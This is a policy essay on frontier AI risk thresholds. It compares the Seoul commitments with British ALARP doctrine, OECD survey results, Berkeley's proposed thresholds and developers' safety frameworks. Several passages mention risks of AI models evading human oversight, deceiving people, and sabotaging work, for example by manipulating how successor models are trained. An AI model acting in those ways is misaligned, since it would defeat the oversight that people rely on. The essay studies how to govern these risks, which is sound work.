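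The commitments use the idea of proportionality once, in paragraph VII, on transparency. Companies must publish how they are implementing the commitments unless doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". This roughly resembles an ALARP duty, under which a company must act unless the burden is out of proportion to the gain. But the drafters applied it only to publication, and included no equivalent duty to take safety measures that reduce risk.

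The remaining argument for such a duty rests on the word "intolerable". If a risk is not intolerable, the argument goes, it must be tolerable, and HSE defined tolerating a risk as keeping it under review and reducing it where possible. Britain co-hosted the summit, which makes the connection more plausible. But this sense of "tolerable" was technical even in Britain, where HSE described its usage as new and distinguished the word from "acceptable". None of the 20 companies that have signed the commitments has its headquarters in Britain, and the commitments do not define "intolerable" or use the word "tolerable".

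Legal concepts also transfer poorly between countries. *Tolerable or Acceptable* (Ale, 2005) compared how Britain and the Netherlands regulate major industrial accidents, and concluded that their risk criteria do not necessarily mean the same thing even when the numbers are identical. The criteria depend on the law and history behind them. If identical numbers can differ in meaning, the word "intolerable" alone is unlikely to bring the whole British doctrine with it. Press coverage was also inconsistent. Computer Weekly reported that the companies would set "acceptable risk thresholds" in one article and "unacceptable risk thresholds" in another, *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*. The UK government's press release said the aim was to ensure that thresholds "are not surpassed".

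The ministers' statement adds little. In paragraph 1.1, which the Australian Government reproduces, the ministers encourage everyone involved in AI to seek to "assess, prevent, mitigate and remedy adverse impacts". This covers harms of every size, so it applies to risks below any threshold. But it is only encouragement, and the ministers did not say how much mitigation is enough.

A duty to reduce risk that is already below the intolerable line would not have been hard to write. The second draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published seven months after Seoul, outlined one. Raman and colleagues quote a passage that gives two grounds on which a developer should stop because its mitigations are insufficient. The first is failing to keep risk below an unacceptable level, and the second is failing at "appropriately mitigating risk that is below an unacceptable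 level". The Seoul commitments include a version of the first but nothing like the second.

### Four readings of the same line

The companies did not describe the region below their thresholds, so readers have understood the line in different ways, sometimes within one document. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*, an account by the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD of a session they convened in Paris, describes thresholds as points above which additional mitigations are necessary. It also describes the companies' thresholds as points at which risks would be unacceptable, and says that thresholds address "how safe is safe enough".

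Suppose the company whose model poses a 1 in 20,000 yearly risk could halve that risk by checking the identity of people who ask detailed questions about pathogens. The checks would cost £300,000 a year, and an attack would kill 10,000 people. Halving the risk removes a 1 in 40,000 chance of 10,000 deaths, or 0.25 expected deaths a year. At £2 million for each death prevented, the value used in the earlier nuclear example, the benefit is £500,000 a year. These figures are invented, but on them the checks would be worth making even under an ordinary cost-benefit test. Whether the company must make them depends on what the threshold means.

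| Reading | What the threshold marks | Must the company add the checks? |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition line | A risk that no company may run | No. The model is on the permitted side of the line |
| Trigger for safeguards | The point at which the company must add particular safeguards | Only if its safety framework lists them |
| Complete acceptance criterion | The most risk that society is willing to accept | No. The remaining risk is acceptable |
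| Unfinished tolerability structure | The top of a region in which risk must keep falling | Yes. They cost less than they are worth |

The last sentence of paragraph IV, on not developing or deploying a model at all, supports the prohibition reading. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes this as a strong pre-commitment that puts preventing emergencies ahead of commercial pressure. Newman and colleagues call intolerable thresholds one of the only mechanisms by which companies may be willing to say no to a release. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* places the Seoul texts in a tradition of prohibiting some risks rather than managing them, which includes the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines.

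The comparison with weapons bans goes too far, because Paragraph IV is better understood as a conditional prohibition. A company may release a dangerous model if its safeguards bring the risk below the threshold, whereas a state that has renounced chemical weapons cannot keep a stockpile, however well guarded. A strict ban would probably also forbid the model in the example, because its risk without safeguards is 1 in 1,000, ten times the threshold. The conditional prohibition leaves open whether a company has any further duty once the risk is below the threshold, just as a speed limit doesn't settle whether a driver under the limit is driving carefully.

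The trigger reading fits how developers have since used thresholds. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many actions in safety frameworks follow "if-then commitments", in which a model reaching a set capability triggers a set response. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of published frameworks, defines capability thresholds as levels that would pose severe risk and require new mitigations. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* compares the Seoul texts to weapons bans and, in the same section, describes the companies' thresholds as triggers for mitigation.

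A trigger can be stricter than paragraph IV in one respect. If the framework lists identity checks for models with a certain capability, the company must add them even when the residual risk is already far below its limit. But once the company has added every safeguard on the list, the trigger gives it no reason to look for more. It also doesn't have to add any of the extra safeguards to a model just short of the capability, even if some would be cheap.

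On the acceptance reading, a risk below the line needs no further justification. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) comes close to this reading when it tells developers to set a risk tolerance, a level of risk they commit not to exceed. It defines this as the total risk society is willing to accept from AI systems, and says regulators should in principle set it through a democratic process. It uses American aviation as its example, where the regulator limits catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft.

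Treating every risk below the line as acceptable makes sense if the line is low enough. The aviation limit is extremely strict, so a manufacturer that meets it has already done a great deal to reduce risk. But an intolerable threshold marks the highest risk that anyone may run, which is a poor guide to what people would accept without further effort to reduce it. A company that set its threshold at the British nuclear ceiling for the public and accepted everything below it could do nothing about a risk almost a hundred times higher than the level at which inspectors usually stop asking for reductions. The Seoul companies did not say that risks below their thresholds are acceptable, so this reading adds as much to the text as the tolerability reading does.

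The tolerability reading treats the threshold as the upper boundary of a British-style structure whose other parts are still missing. One argument for it combines the two Seoul texts, with the companies' "intolerable" threshold as the upper line, the ministers' "severe" threshold as the lower one, and a middle region between them. However, the lines are not on the same scale, because only the companies' threshold takes safeguards into account. The model in the example could be above the ministers' line, with a risk of 1 in 1,000 without safeguards, and below the company's line, with a risk of 1 in 20,000 after safeguards. Neither text has a rule for such a model beyond the company's duty to stay under its own limit.

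Raman and colleagues come closer to describing a middle region. In a footnote, they define a "critical" level of risk, which begins with any substantial increase in capability or risk and is distinctly lower than the intolerable level. They also suggest that regulators could forbid particular uses even before risk reaches the critical level, if the estimates are very uncertain. For example, a model with even a slight risk of leaking private data might be unsuitable for health records but suitable elsewhere. Such a ban would restrict where a company may use a model without requiring the company to keep making it safer. The band between the critical and intolerable levels might also disappear in practice, because Raman and colleagues advise developers to set their working thresholds for intolerable risk at roughly the "substantial" level too.

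Other writers have discussed ALARP in relation to frontier AI without deriving it from the Seoul commitments. Koessler and colleagues quote the Seoul texts and describe ALARP as one way other industries use a pair of thresholds. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies the principle, taken from British safety practice, to safety cases for frontier models. It raises the concern that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity of the harm appears infinite and an ordinary risk calculation no longer works. It suggests that ALARP eases this difficulty.

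The tolerability reading of Seoul is therefore mainly an inference from the word "intolerable" and from British doctrine, not an established interpretation. It is compatible with the text, since nothing the companies signed rules out a duty to reduce risks that fall below the line, but they can keep every promise they made without accepting such a duty. Paragraph IV is most accurately described as a conditional prohibition, and the trigger reading best describes how companies have put it into practice.

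### Duty first, lines later

In Britain, operators had to reduce risk for decades before there was an official figure for how much was too much. The courts had defined "reasonably practicable" by 1949, Parliament created a general duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable in 1974, and HSE published its limits only in 1988. In Seoul, the companies promised to set a limit without a comparable duty to reduce risk below it.

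Putting the line in the right place matters less when there is also a duty to reduce risk below it. According to Rimington and colleagues, British regulators do not use tolerability limits "as instruments of precise control" and rely on ALARP to bring the risk down. They treat numerical estimates as one input to a judgement. If HSE had set its ceiling ten times too high, operators would still have had to do whatever was reasonably practicable to reduce risks that were already below it. The Seoul commitments contain little else that would correct a similar mistake in an AI company's threshold.

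An overly optimistic risk estimate has the same effect, and Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds give companies an incentive to produce one. Such estimates also weaken ALARP, because underestimating a risk means underestimating the benefit of reducing it. But a British operator that underestimated its risk would still have to follow good practice.

Rimington and colleagues write that under the British ALARP duty "it is never allowable to go backwards", and that an operator must always consider going forwards, subject to cost. The Seoul companies, by contrast, may revise their approach if they explain why, and they did not promise that a revised threshold would be at least as strict as the old one.

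Measures other than ALARP could also push risk down. Rimington and colleagues suggested that if the Dutch could not adopt ALARP, more precise accident targets combined with a flexible approach to solving problems might work instead. An AI threshold that became stricter on a fixed schedule would work in a similar way, but the companies did not promise such a schedule.

Ale's comparison of Britain and the Netherlands is a reason not to exaggerate the importance of legal form. The two countries' systems differed widely in law and history but produced very similar levels of risk and patterns of land use, which he found surprising. However, both countries had quantified criteria and used quantitative risk analysis, whereas the Seoul companies may choose thresholds that are not stated as risks.

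A company could supply the missing principle by adding a sentence about reasonable practicability to its safety framework. But by the time HSE drew its lines, Britain also had a statute that put the burden of proof on the operator, and it had inspectors who could act if the operator's answer was poor. Rimington and colleagues stress that ALARP depends on a technically competent regulator that has the legal freedom to use its judgement and can argue with the operator about what more is possible. Without such a regulator, the company would decide for itself both what the next safety measure is worth and whether its cost is too high.

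## What did the governments' work on thresholds produce after Seoul?

The ministers in Seoul hoped to consider proposals for thresholds at the Paris summit in February 2025. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, surveyed experts, consulted the public, and convened a discussion in Paris with the UK AI Security Institute. Outside researchers drafted thresholds for governments to use, but governments do not appear to have agreed on a shared one by December 2026. When the OECD survey asked experts about a duty to reduce risk to a level as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), many liked the idea.

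### What experts told the OECD

The OECD launched its consultation in July 2024, two months after Seoul, with a notice titled *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*. It later extended the deadline from 10 September to 1 October, and 45 people took part.

The expert survey was larger. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) report in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that 166 of the 379 invited experts took part between mid-September and mid-October 2024. Of those invited, 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 were researchers from outside it. Participants rated their agreement with 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Every question was optional, and 114 to 120 people answered those about how many thresholds there should be.

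Several of these statements described the parts of a British-style structure.

| Statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| There should be a threshold above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| There should be a threshold below which risk is broadly acceptable and needs no additional mitigation | 0.91 |
| Between those thresholds, companies should keep risk ALARP | 0.90 |
| There should be more than two tiers of risk thresholds | 0.50 |
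| There should be two tiers, one for unacceptable and one for broadly acceptable risks | 0.02 |
| There should be a single threshold for unacceptable risks | −0.67 |

The ALARP statement specified that companies would have to add mitigations unless the costs were grossly disproportionate to the benefits, so respondents knew what they were endorsing. Like most ALARP diagrams, it applied this duty only to risks between the two lines, whereas British regulators now apply it at every level of risk.

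Respondents supported an upper line, a lower line and a duty between them, but were neutral on whether there should be two tiers. Almost a quarter neither agreed nor disagreed, and about 9% said they did not know. Some participants thought the right number of tiers depended on the context. The low score for a single threshold is hard to interpret, because some people may have been objecting to one limit for every kind of harm. Respondents strongly supported (1.22) setting different thresholds for different harms, such as deaths and economic damage.

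The survey is therefore good evidence that an ALARP duty seemed reasonable to many AI experts in 2024. It is weaker evidence that they would have chosen ALARP over other rules for the middle region, such as using the best available technology, because none of its statements offered one. Schuett and colleagues also warn that the survey may have implied that thresholds were desirable, since it never asked whether they were.

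Respondents supported an upper line but did not clearly support enforcing it strictly. They were neutral (0.00) on a statement that, because risk estimates are unreliable, companies should not treat a risk threshold as a strict rule against deployment. An intolerable threshold is such a rule by definition. Respondents agreed much more strongly (1.49) that a company whose model exceeds a risk threshold should scrutinise the model further before deploying it.

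They were more willing to stop a model because of what it could do. If a model crossed a red line, which the survey defined as a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards, they wanted the company to pause development and deployment (1.27). They gave less support (0.83) to pausing when a model exceeds a capability threshold and the company cannot provide adequate mitigations. A pause under those conditions is close to what the companies had promised in Seoul.

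Of the 98 statements, respondents disagreed most with the one saying that companies alone should set thresholds (−1.43). They preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). They worried that conflicts of interest could influence the thresholds (1.54) and that companies might play down risks to stay below them (1.44).

Opinion was less clear on where the numbers should come from. Expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis each received moderate support, at around 0.6. Respondents were neutral (−0.02) about using the risks that people already accept in everyday life. HSE had largely used those everyday risks to set its nuclear thresholds, so anyone who adopted the British figures would also be relying on a method that these experts did not particularly favour.

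About a fifth of respondents worked in the private sector, and they differed from the rest on some practical points. They were neutral (−0.08) on Koessler and colleagues' recommendation to base capability thresholds on risk thresholds, while the others mildly supported it (0.70). They also showed weaker support for notifying an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). These differences are based on a small number of people.

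The public consultation revealed less about the middle region. Its questions covered requirements for systems that exceed a threshold, but not for systems below one. The most common suggestions were continuous monitoring and testing (15 people) and rules on accountability and liability (13). Many participants discussed thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model, and 26 of them wanted other kinds of threshold as well. Thirteen discussed risk thresholds, but one objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability."

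The researchers presented preliminary results to the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures on 14 November 2024. According to an OECD summary (2025), participants questioned whether thresholds suit every risk. Speed limits, for example, make sense because the danger rises substantially above a certain value. Where danger rises steadily, any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and a duty to keep reducing the risk becomes more important. Some experts also pointed out that deciding how much risk to tolerate is a value judgement, although evidence can show how high the risk is.

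At the same meeting, the group discussed what to work on in 2025. One proposal was to identify red lines for AI that were technically achievable and politically feasible. An expert called this timely, but the group converged on writing scenarios of how AI might develop and affect society.

### Berkeley's thresholds for intolerable risk

Meanwhile, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, were drafting the kind of thresholds the ministers had in mind. They held a roundtable in November 2024, published a working paper the same month and revised it after a workshop in December. The working paper covered only malicious use of a model's capabilities. The version that Raman and colleagues released in early 2025 added harms that build up gradually as people come to rely on AI in important areas of life.

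They recommended thresholds in eight categories:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- model autonomy, meaning the loss of human oversight
- persuasion and manipulation
- deception
- toxicity, including sexual abuse material
- discrimination
- socioeconomic disruption

This is much broader than the ministers' statement, which named only chemical and biological weapons and the evasion of human oversight. It also mixes sudden disasters with slow damage, and a threshold that works for one may not suit the other. Raman and colleagues accept this, and suggest that for misinformation, regulators might restrict some uses or require mitigation with any substantial increase in risk, rather than halt development.

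Raman and colleagues begin their principles with a margin of safety, because risk estimates and safeguard tests are both uncertain. They say developers should compare each model with a suitable baseline, distinguish minimal from substantial increases in risk, and examine how models behave together as well as alone. Developers should also estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, adding qualitative judgement where the numbers are poor. Raman and colleagues want a wide range of people to help set thresholds, and they put the burden on developers to show that their models are safe, as British law does with nuclear operators.

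Their most precise threshold concerns weapons that could cause mass casualties. It relies on studies that compare people who have only the internet with people who also have the model, and experts grade the plans each group produces. The risk is intolerable if the model raises the estimated chance of success at any stage of an attack by at least 25 percentage points. The same figure applies to experts' grades for a plan's accuracy or completeness. If the results are expressed relative to human experts, the limit is halfway between a novice's performance and an expert's.

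Because the threshold is an absolute increase, it can miss large relative ones. A model that raised the chance of success from 40% to 66% would cross the threshold, but one that raised it from 1% to 20% would not, even though it would make success twenty times as likely. The threshold works as a capability threshold because it measures how much a model helps an attacker, not how often attacks would happen. Comparing it with a risk threshold like the British nuclear ceiling would also require an estimate of how many people might attempt an attack.

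The Berkeley paper comes closer than the Seoul commitments to setting a duty for risks below the intolerable threshold. Raman and colleagues write that minimal increases in risk are "not necessarily intolerable", but should prompt developers to look harder for other dangerous capabilities and to invest adequately in mitigation before an increase becomes substantial. The paper gives no test of how much investment is adequate, whereas Britain uses gross disproportion. It also sets no level of risk at which a developer may stop investing in mitigation. The closest it comes is a 10% increase on a single measure, such as accuracy, which it gives as an example of a detectable but less than significant effect.

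Raman and colleagues also hold that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk, but that regulators should give guidance on weighing substantial risks against substantial benefits before a model reaches that point. This resembles the British structure, except that Raman and colleagues consider whether a model's benefits justify its risks, whereas ALARP is a test of whether one more safety measure is worth its cost. A model's benefits could easily justify its risks even if its developer had left out a cheap safeguard.

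Raman and colleagues also describe how risk can grow while every model stays below its threshold. This can happen when a model's marginal risk, the risk it adds to a chosen baseline, is measured against other models already on the market. Suppose each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by 10 percentage points over the model before it. No model crosses a 25-point threshold, but after three releases the chance is 30 points higher than it was with the internet alone. Raman and colleagues therefore warn against comparing a model only with its predecessors, especially when developers publish the weights and cannot withdraw them. A fixed baseline would solve this problem, but developers would still not have to make any model safer than the threshold requires.

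### Lessons from four other industries

In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a report for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, Behrens and Özcan examined how governments regulate nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. They found a similar division of labour in all four. A government agency defines how much risk is acceptable, weighing the technology's benefits against its dangers. Companies have to show that their products or plants are safe enough, and inspectors return to check. In AI, by contrast, they found that developers mostly governed themselves, using loosely defined conditions that might or might not lead to loosely defined action.

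The industries express the limit differently. The American nuclear regulator requires operators to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year, and the chance of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. France's limit for reactor failure is a tenth of the American one. Food regulators cap the amount of pesticide residue, and producers identify the points in their process where they can control a hazard. Airlines use safety management systems to look for new risks during everyday operations.

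The American medicines regulator also sets upper limits, in its case on the rate of adverse events. But it and its counterparts in Denmark and Japan also assess whether a drug's benefits to the patient outweigh its risks, and Denmark's agency may revise its assessment as evidence comes in after release. Weighing benefits against risks is easier to defend for medicines than for frontier AI, because the patient who bears the risk also receives the benefit, while the victims of an attack planned with a model's help may never have used the model.

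Behrens and Özcan present ALARP as Britain's approach to nuclear safety and note that numerical thresholds matter less there than in the United States or France. They describe it as reducing risk to the lowest level that is "economically and technically feasible". This is stricter than the legal test of gross disproportion, although they mention that operators can use cost to justify stopping further reductions. They do not list a duty to keep reducing risk among the features that the four industries share. Their strongest lesson for AI is that no company in these industries sets its own limit.

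### The session in Paris

The UK AI Security Institute and the OECD included some of these industries in a session on thresholds at the Paris meeting, officially called the AI Action Summit. Participants included representatives of nuclear power, aviation, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. The EU AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models, also took part, as did two non-profit organisations, Humane Intelligence and SaferAI.

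The main dispute was over whether thresholds for AI could use precise probabilities, as nuclear and aviation regulators do. Sceptics argued that frontier AI is new, changes constantly and has produced little data on past incidents. They added that it has so many uses that nobody can easily list the ways it might cause harm. Others replied that nuclear power was still new when people began discussing thresholds for it.

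British history only weakly supports that reply, because the nuclear industry was decades old when HSE published its limits. It better supports the idea that a young industry can work under a duty to reduce risk before anyone can set a reliable numerical limit.

Participants also discussed how to connect a limit on risk to a limit on capability, which is much easier to test. According to the institute and the OECD, uncertainty about how to model risk had led developers to set thresholds in different ways. Developers had nonetheless focused on similar dangers, usually weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomy. Some participants warned that this agreement might be groupthink, and that the evidence differed too much between dangers to justify a single standard. Others pointed out that a precise probability can hide the value judgement behind it.

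The organisers ended with three sets of open questions about how to measure each type of threshold without making it easy to game, how to build agreement between AI specialists and experts from other fields, and what should happen when a model crosses a threshold. They did not ask what a developer should do about a model that stays below a threshold.

### Did any summit adopt a threshold?

The Paris session was an expert discussion with no power to adopt anything. The institute and the OECD wrote that the session had "started this urgent process" of involving governments, companies and the public in setting thresholds.

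The wider summit does not seem to have adopted a threshold either. Raman and colleagues recount that in January 2025 The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, and its partners had published a consultation report urging the participants in Paris to add concrete thresholds to the companies' voluntary commitments. They also asked the international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, to help provide a roadmap. Four months after the summit, Newman and colleagues wrote that most thresholds were still those defined by prominent companies. They called the institutes' early work promising, but wanted independent oversight to include helping to decide where the thresholds should be, as well as testing models.

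Calls for governments to act continued. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes closed-door talks at its 2025 roundtable on diplomatic routes to "measurable and enforceable red line thresholds". The need for such talks suggests that neither the Paris declaration nor the network had produced a set of thresholds. The January 2026 research on cyber threats also found that no authoritative set existed.

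The evidence on the 2026 India summit is less direct. Britain's plans for an international agreement, announced that November, do not build on any threshold from the summit or from the network of institutes. Leaving one out would be surprising if governments had agreed on it, so they most likely had not.

### From Seoul to the Manchester Compact

By late 2026, the G20 group of major economies had become another forum for these negotiations. On 2 September, its members agreed to *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which opens with AI's promise for productivity, competitiveness and scientific progress. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reported that members backed an American-led approach that relies on existing regulators and is cautious about creating new ones, but that they still disagreed about oversight and safety.

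China and Russia both supported the framework, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). But in the same week, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety boundaries to assert control over the technology, and a shared threshold would be such a boundary.

Britain proposed something more ambitious on 30 November. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. He called for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The announcement, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), sets out four guardrails:

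- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public know about them.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The "line in the sand" is the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. Like an intolerable threshold, it allows no exceptions, but it includes no way to measure control and no limit on the chance of losing it. The emphasis has changed since Seoul, where the ministers were more tentative about losing control of AI than about its use to make weapons.

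The guardrail on independent checks goes further than the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised only to explain how, if at all, outsiders took part. An expert who checks whether a developer is "managing" a risk needs to know how much management is enough, which the Seoul commitments left open. An ALARP duty is one possible answer. The Prime Minister's Office did not say how much is enough, but it said the AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

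The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's view that existing safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems. If the institute is right, a developer would struggle to show that its residual risk was below any threshold, whether a company or a government had set it.

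On 2 December, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the British government would seek an international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. Britain's timetable therefore depends on other countries, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of both the United States and China.

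## What do developers' safety frameworks require below their thresholds?

Governments had not agreed on any shared thresholds by December 2026, so AI companies apply the limits in their own safety frameworks. Most of these are capability thresholds that trigger new safeguards or a new argument that the risk is low enough. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, but Anthropic makes several narrower promises that would reduce risk whatever its current level. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met one of its thresholds.

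### Anthropic's plans and recommendations

Anthropic first published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023, before the Seoul summit, and has revised it many times. Version 3.4 (2026), in effect since July 2026, has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons, and the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop new ones. Another threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage, for example by manipulating how their successors are trained. The last covers the automation of research, especially AI research.

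For each threshold, Anthropic lists plans it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. For novel weapons, it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely, even when the attackers are well resourced. Anthropic itself plans to extend the protections it already uses against known weapons to the most likely routes to new ones, and to advise policymakers on detection and response. It writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally.

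This division replaced a stricter promise in the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which allowed the company to deploy a model that had passed a threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place and confirming that the model needed no further ones. Anthropic now describes that policy as a commitment to reduce its models' absolute risk to "acceptable levels" regardless of what other developers did. It dropped the commitment because of what it calls a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would determine the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

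At Anthropic, crossing a threshold no longer stops a model by itself. Every three to six months the company publishes a Risk Report, where it assesses the risk that remains after its safeguards and explains whether the model's benefits justify it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next. Because benefits can justify risk, a very useful model could pass even if it lacked a safeguard that would cost little to add, as it could under the Berkeley researchers' proposal.

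Other parts of the policy come closer to a duty to keep reducing risk. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its protections against the production of known weapons, to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described, and to make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. British operators work under a firmer version of this rule. The company in the earlier example broke no Seoul promise when it relaxed its safeguards to save money. Under Anthropic's policy, it would have to disclose the change and would find it hard to argue that a near doubling of the risk was insignificant.

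Anthropic also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals meant to raise its standards over time. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had met two of them. One was to launch a group of ambitious research projects, and the company replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects. The goals are not "hard commitments", but Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot meet it.

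The provision closest to ALARP is in an appendix on competitors in Anthropic's framework, under the heading "General upleveling". Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard reduces one of its priority risks significantly better than its own, and if it could match it at comparable or lower cost. The promise applies whatever a model's capabilities. Like ALARP, it combines good practice with a cost test, but the test compares Anthropic's cost with the competitor's, not with the value of the risk removed. An ALARP duty would require the identity checks in the earlier example, whereas this promise would apply only if a competitor had adopted them first. Even then, Anthropic would not necessarily delay a model to add them.

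Outside reviewers of a Risk Report must also recommend ways of "further reducing identified risks". ONR asks nuclear operators what more they could do to reduce risk and requires them to justify not doing it. Anthropic has not promised to give a reason when it doesn't follow a reviewer's recommendation.

### "Sufficiently minimized"

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must meet the same standard during development, whether or not it intends to release the model. In a separate document published in May 2026 to show how it complies with Californian and European law, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious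 risks.

On its own, "minimize" would be stricter than ALARP, since a company would have to reduce risk as far as possible regardless of expense. "Sufficiently" removes that implication but sets no other standard. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that sufficiently minimizing the risk would be both necessary and enough for any dangerous capability, so the phrase doesn't specify what the capability in question requires. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced "stronger requirements" for what the phrase means in practice. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, recommends the type and level of safeguards for each case.

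Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously refused to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". That limit was loose, but it was easier to check than the rule that replaced it because it specified the result that safeguards had to achieve.

OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds are both levels of capability, and OpenAI applies the same test of sufficiency at each. A model that moves from High to Critical needs safeguards earlier in its lifecycle, but the framework's general rule does not require them to reduce risk any further. The two thresholds therefore differ from the lower and upper lines of a tolerability framework, which have a middle region between them. The general rule also sets no standard for a model just short of High.

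### Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese signatories

Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. When a model reaches a misuse level, the company prepares a safety case, which an internal governance body must find adequate before general release. Below that level, the company relies on early-warning tests, which give it time to prepare for a later model, as they did with Gemini 2.5 in 2025.

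Meta's framework of February 2025 came closer to a set of risk tiers. Meta would stop developing a model if it posed a critical risk that the company could not mitigate, and would not release a high-risk model until it had reduced the risk to "moderate". Meta therefore stated how far it had to reduce the risk, which OpenAI did not. But moderate risk then served as an acceptance criterion. Meta could release a model at that level with whatever mitigations it thought appropriate, and did not commit to looking for more.

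None of the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai, was among the 12 companies that had published a framework by late 2025. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which had not signed the commitments, published the most detailed Chinese proposal with the consultancy Concordia AI in 2025. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists it among independent proposals for managing frontier risk.

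### The case for capability thresholds

Developers can reasonably argue for setting thresholds by what a model can do, because they can test its abilities before release. The probability of an attack is harder to estimate because it depends on people they cannot observe. A nuclear operator can draw on the failure rates of pumps and valves, but the Frontier Model Forum has described AI developers' task as preparing for "capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged".

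Anthropic's experience is also a reason not to specify safeguards too early. Its older policies listed the controls that each future level of capability would require. Anthropic came to regard such lists as "overly rigid", and now prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue about the risk from its systems. British safety law similarly set goals for operators and left the methods to them, but British operators submit their arguments to a regulator that can reject them. Anthropic acknowledges this gap, writing that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are adequate.

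Capabilities can also be hard to measure. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Anthropic took on this extra work below the threshold because it was unsure where the model stood, so the work served as a margin of safety.

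### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

The most detailed comparison of the companies' documents is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025), by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI. It scores all 12 published frameworks on each of 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. With each score it gives the reasoning, supporting quotations and a suggested improvement.

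Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 51%, the score a company would get by adopting the best practice among the 12 companies on every criterion.

| Dimension | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
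| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The low ceiling for analysis and evaluation matters most here, because that dimension includes deciding how much risk to accept. A company could greatly improve its governance by copying its peers, but it would find little to copy on risk analysis. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

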